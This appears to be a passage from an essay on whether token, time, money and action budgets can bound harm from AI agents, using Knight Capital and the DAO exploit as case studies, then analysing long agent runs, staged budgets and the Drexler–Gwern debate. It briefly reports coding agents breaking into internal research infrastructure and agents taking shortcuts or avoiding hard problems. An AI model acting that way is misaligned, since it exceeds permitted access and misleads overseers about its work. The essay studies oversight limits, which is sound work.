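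All of these bounds multiply the risk under the trusted distribution, so they are only as good as that distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines the case where it is a model trained to imitate a trusted policy. The training data is too limited to rule out some actions that the trusted policy would never take, so the imitator gives them a meaningful probability. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 10,000, taking the best of 1,000 samples limits the chance of choosing that action only to 10%.

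Training can also raise the starting risk. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta trained Llama 2 further on outputs chosen by best-of-n sampling. If such training copied a best-of-1,000 selection perfectly, the chance of a given answer could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. Taking the best of 1,000 samples from the new model would multiply the risk by up to 1,000 again, so the bound would reach 100% with the same budget at the time of use.

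Selection also compounds over several steps. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps in a row, each of which the trusted model has a 10% chance of taking. The chance of all six is one in a million. If the program instead draws ten candidates at each step and takes the one with the highest score, and the score ranks the dangerous steps highest, each step has a 65% chance. All six then have a 7.6% chance, about 76,000 times the original, after sixty samples in total.

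This doesn't contradict the bound of Np, because after five dangerous steps the sixth has a one in ten chance even without selection, rather than one in a million. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and compounding is one way this can happen. Selecting among 60 complete plans would restore the factor of 60, but the program would have to generate all the plans in full before comparing them.

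A capable planner chooses each step for what it makes possible later, and this breaks the bound. The NH bound holds however the agent chooses its steps, but it requires a ceiling on the harm from each step.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in ordinary trading software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

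Knight's software took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. Its servers still held code, unused since 2003, that had counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician copied new software to only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code, so the eighth server ran the old code and sent orders with no count to stop it.

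The system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks to fill 212 customer orders. After about 45 minutes, Knight held roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It had lost an average of $10 million a minute but only about $115 per trade. Knight's trades also affected other investors by moving the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of this, a $2 million position limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but no program enforced it. Staff had to spot breaches on a screen that didn't show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. They saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly identify the source. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then started running the old code as well.

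The SEC also found that Knight's position limits for some trading groups did not count orders that were still outstanding. This is the same fault as recording the cost of a model call only when the reply arrives. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. The rule requires automatic controls that block orders beyond preset capital limits.

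### A theft within the computation limits

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, where computation is paid for in gas and capped for every transaction. It had raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). A member could leave by "splitting" from the fund and taking a share of its money into a new one.

On 17 June, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that an attacker was draining the DAO by calling the split function again from inside the first call, collecting the money many times in one transaction. Phil Daian (2016) explains in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* that the program sent the money before reducing the member's balance. Each inner call therefore found the full balance still there, much as parallel subagents can all read the same unspent budget.

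Gas didn't prevent the theft, because the attacker could pay for all the computation the calls needed. Ethereum's limit on how deeply calls could nest allowed only about 30 repetitions per transaction, but the attacker got around this by moving the membership tokens to a second account before the program cancelled them, then moving them back and starting again. Each transaction stayed within its limits, but there was no limit on the total across transactions.

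The attacker took about $53 million, according to Hacking Distributed (2016). Fortune quoted an open letter, supposedly from the attacker, whose writer claimed to have used a "feature" of the code and rightfully earned 3,641,694 ether, Ethereum's currency. Whoever wrote the letter was right in one respect that matters for budgets, because the program carried out only operations that its code allowed.

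A built-in delay prevented the attacker from withdrawing the stolen money from the new fund for about 27 days. Meanwhile, a group of rescuers used the same flaw to move the DAO's remaining money, originally worth around $100 million, into a fund of their own. Buterin advised developers to keep less than about $10 million in most Ethereum programs until they knew more about preventing such bugs.

### Which caps track harm

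The two cases allow a rough comparison of what different caps would have done. The Knight estimates assume that losses built up evenly and that every trade lost the average amount.

| Cap | Knight Capital | The DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Little effect, because sending an order takes very little | Already in force, and the theft stayed within it |
| Running time | A five-minute limit would have allowed a loss of about $51 million | Little effect on an attacker who can start another transaction |
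| Number of actions | 100 trades per customer order would have allowed a loss of about $2.4 million | Depends on whether each inner call counts as an action |
| Money at risk | Enforcing the $2 million position limit would have allowed a loss of about $140,000 | Holding only $10 million would have limited the theft to $10 million |
| Permitted actions | A ban on trading more shares than the customer ordered would have stopped the fault | A ban on starting a split inside another split would have stopped this method |

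Caps on money and on permitted actions limit outcomes best because they restrict what causes the damage. The harm done per token or per second varies, so a minute of running time can produce a weather report or, as at Knight, a $10 million loss.

They also have gaps. A cap on money at risk covers only monetary losses, so an agent with a $200 spending limit can still publish a customer's medical records. A list of permitted actions limits each action separately, but harmless actions can cause harm in combination. For example, the DAO let members split from it and let their programs call it, and the theft needed both.

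In the bound of NH, permissions limit H, the harm one action can do, and a budget that caps actions limits N, the number of actions. An agent that may issue up to 100 refunds of up to $50 each can lose at most $5,000 through refunds. Removing either limit removes the guarantee. If the agent can also email customers, the guarantee doesn't cover harm from the emails.

### The argument over less search

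People who favour budgets can still argue that a system that searches less is less likely to find an extreme plan. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this claim. In their model, an agent maximizes a fixed outcome reward that only approximates what its designer wants. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence.

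They give the example of a humanoid robot. If an untrained network chose its movements, it would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Making such an agent safe through its reward alone would take an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. But if its capability is kept at the right level, the same imperfect reward produces valuable results.

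A small model of best-of-n sampling shows what "the right level" can mean. Suppose the value of an ordinary plan is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, so that the best of n plans is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. Suppose also that one plan in a million scores higher than any ordinary plan but destroys something worth L. The table gives the average value of the chosen plan.

| Plans sampled | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 |
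|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.2 | −4.8 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | −92 |

The best number of samples is about 1/(pL), which is 100 in the middle column and 10 in the last. Beyond that point, the added risk of the rare disaster outweighs the improvement from more search. A designer who estimated L at 10,000 when it was 100,000 would choose 100 samples and do worse than with one.

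Less search may also make flaws in other safeguards less likely to be exposed. If a penalty for side effects contains a flaw, an agent that stops at a fairly low figure may never find it. Arbital makes this point but warns that designers should still make each safeguard as sound as they can and not rely on mildness to make up for a known flaw.

Budgets can also give people more time to notice a problem if the agent pauses when it reaches its limit. The Knight and DAO cases suggest that the pause has to come before the effects are final. Knight's staff saw the positions growing while the market was open but couldn't stop the losses in time. The DAO's rescuers had weeks because the stolen money couldn't move. A token cap doesn't create that kind of delay, but an operator can by holding an agent's payments or deletions for a day before they take effect.

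The opposing view is that a clever plan can be short. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of only $168 to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Arbital warns that a mildly optimizing agent might still find a low-effort plan that fills galaxies with pink cars. The effort a plan takes may put no limit on its consequences if the world already contains something powerful that a small action can set off, such as a market connection or a flaw in a program that holds $150 million.

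A related objection is that the same limit on search can lose nearly all of its protection as systems improve. Taylor and colleagues consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system being unable to come up with a particular strategy, as a limit on search does. If a better model raises each sample's chance of containing a disastrous plan from one in a million to one in a hundred, ten samples have a 9.6% chance of including one, and 1,000 samples almost certainly will.

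The disagreement is largely about how much search it takes to find a dangerous plan. A budget lowers the risk roughly in proportion if such plans are rare and hard to find, but does little if they are among the first a capable model would think of. This probably varies by task. An operator can get some evidence by sampling many plans for a task, without carrying any out, and counting the unacceptable ones. The method works only if reviewers can recognize a bad plan, and finding none in 1,000 plans is weak evidence about one-in-a-million events.

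*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this kind of uncertainty is itself a reason for a limit. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper starts from the premise that a training objective only approximates what developers want, and that a trained model never satisfies even that objective exactly, because its size, data and training are limited.

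Maier and colleagues then ask what happens as training selects models with higher and higher scores. If models with very high true value are more common than models with very large errors in their scores, further optimization remains useful. If very large errors are more common, the top scores come increasingly from models with the largest errors, and optimization eventually makes the true result worse. Developers can't tell in advance which case they face, because they can't write down the true goal as a formula. The researchers conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, and suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

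The theorems behind this argument cover particular families of probability distributions. The claim that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose systems is a judgement that goes beyond them. The argument is also about training, so it doesn't show that limiting a finished model's tokens would have the same effect. Best-of-n sampling raises a similar problem when the model is in use, as the table of sampled plans illustrates, because the right number of samples depends on p and L, and the operator may know neither.

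The same uncertainty makes the limit hard to set, because a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a given limit is safely below it, already past it or far stricter than necessary. Marklund and colleagues show that a useful level of capability exists in their model, but a developer still has to find it for a real system. Starting low and raising the limit in stages helps if the early failures are mild enough to learn from. Knight had such a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether its others could make the same kind of mistake.

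## Whether budgeted agents stay useful when tasks take hours and days

A limit set low enough to stop a runaway agent may also stop an agent that only needs more time. This hardly mattered when agents did jobs that took a person ten minutes, because a generous cap cost little. Agents now take on jobs that would take a person a day or more, and an operator often can't tell whether a run is slow or hopeless until it has used a lot of money.

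### How long agents' tasks have become

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR's usual threshold. The estimate comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a 40-hour working week by late January 2027.

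The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR had misjudged the human times by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size in the new tasks, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

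A 27-hour time horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. METR estimates it by timing people on each task and fitting a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the provider and on the software around the model.

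METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. This matters for budgets because an agent that spends three days on a thousand separate problems can have a small cap on each. Budgeting is harder for a job like debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

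Agents do much worse on the work that people give them in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The kind of work mattered more than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

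Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An operator who set a budget from the benchmark alone would expect agents to finish far more than they do.

### What long runs cost

Running time and cost depend on the model, the job and how the agent uses its time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a hobbyist's experiment in which the model completed the three-dimensional puzzle game. It made 3,336 tool calls, at an average of 17 cents each. The game was paused while the model chose its next move, so about two hours of play took about 24 hours. The table compares this run with three others from 2026: the median runs in which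 two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, and the project in which four Claude agents improved a small language model.

| Run | Running time | Price of tokens | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, puzzle game | About 24 hours | $571 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated network | 42.6 hours | $429 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated network | 15.4 hours | $168 | $11 |
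| Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, model training | 104 hours | $1,074 | $10 for all four |

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a write-up by developers who had early access to the model, estimates that it costs less than $6 an hour to run. The model wrote 33 tokens a second, or about 119,000 an hour, at $50 per million. This estimate seems to cover only output tokens, which would explain why all three Astra runs in the table cost more. The developers spent about $100 on a two-day engineering job and warn that an agent with many subagents uses far more.

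A better score doesn't always cost more. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the two cost about the same per task. An operator switching from Sol to Astra could cut a token cap by two-thirds but should keep the same dollar cap.

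In one of the largest runs, described in Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company behind the coding tool Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, but Fortune (2026) called the browser buggy and incomplete. In another project, agents took more than three weeks to move Cursor's own code from one software framework to another. Lin reports that agents used trillions of tokens on a single goal but gives no price. Even at $1 per million tokens, one trillion would cost $1 million.

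### Setting a cap when some runs never finish

Resource use on long tasks tends to have a heavy tail, meaning a few runs use many times as much as the typical one. Suppose 70% of runs on a task finish within 2 million tokens and use 1 million on average, another 20% finish by 10 million and use 5 million on average, and the remaining 10% never finish.

With a cap of 2 million tokens, the average run uses 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 million, or about 1.9 million per success at the 70% success rate. With a cap of 10 million, the average run uses 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.7 million, or 3 million per success.

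Raising the cap adds 1.4 million tokens and 0.2 successes per task, so each additional success takes 7 million tokens, more than twice the average of 3 million. The higher cap makes sense if a finished task is worth more than 7 million tokens.

The operator could instead keep the low cap and restart failed runs from the beginning. Whether this works depends on why some runs are long.

| Rule | Success rate | Tokens per task | Tokens per success |
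|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 million | 70% | 1.3 million | 1.9 million |
| Cap of 10 million | 90% | 2.7 million | 3.0 million |
| Cap of 2 million, one retry, length is luck | 91% | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Cap of 2 million, one retry, length depends on the task | 70% | 1.9 million | 2.7 million |

If a run is long because the agent happened to start badly, a fresh attempt is better on every measure than raising the cap, but if it is long because the task is hard, the second attempt fails too. METR has some evidence on this from GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the mixed third, so an operator might reasonably allow one fresh attempt and then raise the cap or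 give up.

An operator also has to find out how long the longest runs would take, because when a program stops a run at 2 million tokens, the operator can't tell whether it would have finished at 3 million or never. One remedy is to let one run in twenty, chosen at random, continue to 10 million. In the example, this adds an average of 70,000 tokens per task, about 5%, and the operator gradually learns whether the low cap is stopping work that was nearly done.

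### Releasing the budget in stages

An operator can release the budget in stages. The agent can receive 2 million tokens, stop, and get another 8 million only if a reviewer thinks the work is going well. If the reviewer stops half of the hopeless runs and a tenth of those that would have finished, the success rate is 88% and the average use is 2.24 million tokens, compared with 90% and 2.7 million under a flat cap of 10 million.

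The saving is 460,000 tokens per task, or 46 cents at $1 per million, roughly the rate the AI Security Institute paid on long runs with Claude Opus 4.5. The reviewer checks 30% of the tasks. If each review takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, reviewing costs an average of $3 per task, so the operator loses money. On a similar job a hundred times as large, the saving is $46 and reviewing still costs $3. But the reviewer also mistakenly stops two good runs in every hundred, and if a finished job is worth more than about $2,150, those mistakes outweigh the saving. Staged budgets therefore save money on large jobs of moderate value. On very valuable jobs, the reason to use them is to let a person check the work before it goes further.

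An agent can continue after a pause if the system saves its files, its conversation and the list of running jobs, as Anthropic's hosted sessions do. The problems come mostly from what happens during the pause. A coding agent that resumes after a weekend may find that colleagues have changed the files it was editing, and a paused agent may still hold passwords and rented machines.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work, let the operator return to an earlier version as well as continue. If an agent saves its work every hour and makes a fatal mistake at a random moment, going back loses half an hour of good work on average, plus whatever the agent did after the mistake until someone noticed. Checkpoints take up storage, and restoring one doesn't reverse a refund that the agent has already sent.

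Summaries make very long runs affordable. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt and the agent rereads the whole prompt every time. Over 1,000 steps it reads about 500 million tokens. If it instead replaces the prompt with a 5,000-token summary every 100 steps, it reads about 56 million, a ninth as many. It also loses whatever the summary leaves out, perhaps including an instruction from the first hour. Without summaries, the growing prompt limits the run, because each step costs more than the last until the model can take in no more text. An agent that summarizes well can continue at a steady cost for as long as someone pays for it.

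Lin's team at Cursor combined several of these methods. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and each worker agent worked only on its own task until it was finished. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Lin found that the fresh starts countered drift, in which agents gradually lose sight of the goal. He also acknowledged that agents occasionally ran for far too long, so the judge did not reliably limit their running time.

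### Whether renewal leaves any bound

A renewable budget limits how much the agent does between reviews, but not necessarily the total. If a reviewer approves nine renewals out of ten, the agent gets ten stages on average, but about one project in eight gets more than twenty, and there is no maximum. Refilling a prepaid account automatically has the same effect as approving every renewal.

Reviewers usually renew an agent's budget if it is making progress, which makes this worse for open-ended work. An agent told to improve a codebase can always show some improvement, so an honest reviewer never has a reason to refuse.

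The size of the stages also matters. The table shows three schedules that start with $50.

| Each new stage | Total after six stages | Limit if the reviewer always approves |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | $300 | None |
| Twice the last | $3,150 | None |
| Half the last | $98 | $100 |

Releasing the budget in equal stages interrupts a long project constantly. Doubling each stage needs few reviews, but the sixth approval alone releases $1,600, more than all the earlier ones combined. Halving each stage is the only one of the three schedules that limits total spending even if the reviewer approves every stage, but it leaves the agent nearly useless after the third or fourth. It is more practical to use equal stages up to a fixed ceiling and require someone other than the usual reviewer to raise it. Total spending is then limited only if that person sometimes refuses.

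Waiting for reviews also slows a project. If each stage takes an agent two hours and a reviewer responds in 30 minutes, the project runs at 80% of full speed. If a faster model does the same stage in 30 minutes, the project runs at half speed, and however fast the model gets, each stage still takes at least the 30 minutes spent waiting. An agent that reaches its limit at 8 pm may sit idle until 9 the next morning. Operators can put more work in each stage as models speed up, but reviewers then have more to read and read it less closely.

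### Pressure to raise limits and pressure to set them

Most people who use agents at work have reasons to raise their limits. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) estimates the growth from the same kind of list-price figures. *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (The News International, 2026) reports that the heaviest users passed $7,000 a day by September. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a top figure of $23,000 in November.

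OpenAI's staff don't pay list prices, so these figures show what people do when money hardly limits them. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* repeats a joke by the developer Peter Steinberger that tokens were his main constraint until he joined OpenAI. People outside the company have to pay for their tokens. The essay treats the bill as the price of a token times the number of tokens, and looks for ways to reduce each.

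Bills are a weak restraint on valuable work, though. If a finished task is worth $1,000 and another 10 million tokens cost $10, letting the agent continue pays off as long as it has more than a 1% chance of finishing. An operator who thinks only about cost will stop only the runs that are nearly hopeless. Subscriptions weaken the restraint further. The hobbyist whose agent played the puzzle game paid $200 for a subscription, while the tokens would have cost $571.

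Security failures have sometimes led to tighter limits sooner than costs have. The News International reports that OpenAI's own coding agents broke into internal research infrastructure in July 2026. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59%, but its researchers' use of agents kept rising.

### Bounded tasks or more autonomous agents

Eric Drexler argues that this pressure need not lead to agents without limits, because useful work divides into bounded tasks. A company that wants a bridge asks for a design, a check of that design, and then a construction plan. Each task has a deliverable, a deadline and a budget, and none needs a system that pursues its own goals over many years. Even improving AI consists of such tasks. Drexler doesn't deny that people will build autonomous agents. In a passage that appears in the online post *Unfortunately,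 I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of whether splitting a job helps. Suppose a six-hour job has a 35% chance of success and each three-hour half has a 46% chance. If both halves have to work and nobody checks the first, the chance of success is 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, lower than for the whole job. If someone checks each half and has the agent repeat it until it works, the two halves take 2 × 3/0.46 = 13 hours' worth of work on average, compared with 6/0.35 = 17 hours' worth for repeating the whole job until it works. This saving of about a quarter assumes that attempts are independent and that checking is reliable and adds no work. Some jobs also can't be split in half.

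Drexler's case is therefore strongest where results are easy to check, and the evidence is weaker where they aren't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the standard. When nobody can quickly tell a good intermediate result from a bad one, a reviewer has little basis for judging the work at the boundary between two tasks.

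Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He opposes the proposal to confine AI to giving answers while people carry out every action, but much of his argument also applies to tight budgets. His economic argument is that a person in the loop becomes the slowest step. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. Gwern therefore finds the losses at Knight Capital unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people in its loops. He also expects overseers who can't keep up to approve actions without properly checking them, which is the main danger for staged budgets.

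The other part concerns intelligence. A system that chooses what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to compute gets better results than one that follows a fixed plan. Gwern offers a short proof that the more autonomous system can't do worse, since it could always choose not to act and so match the restricted one. The same reasoning would show that a larger budget can't hurt, because the agent could leave the extra unused. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when to stop, and language models often haven't. On medical questions, for example, extra computation led them to replace good answers with worse ones.

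Gwern's argument about choosing how long to compute is a stronger objection to small fixed budgets for each part of a job than to a limit on the whole job. An agent with 100 million tokens for a project can use 60 million on the one hard part. It keeps most of the advantage that Gwern describes, and the operator still limits total use.

Experience in 2026 partly supports both men. Cursor's team first gave agents equal status and let them coordinate among themselves. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. Later, under a looser arrangement, agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The project moved forward once each worker had a single task with a clear end, much as Drexler would suggest. But the planners kept creating new tasks and could start other planners, so the project remained open-ended even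 though each worker's job was bounded. Lin also preferred GPT-5.2 for long runs because Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, so competition between models favored the one that kept going.

Dividing one fixed budget among the planners and everything they started, as in Ye and Tan's contracts, would have limited that project, but a cap on each worker would not have.
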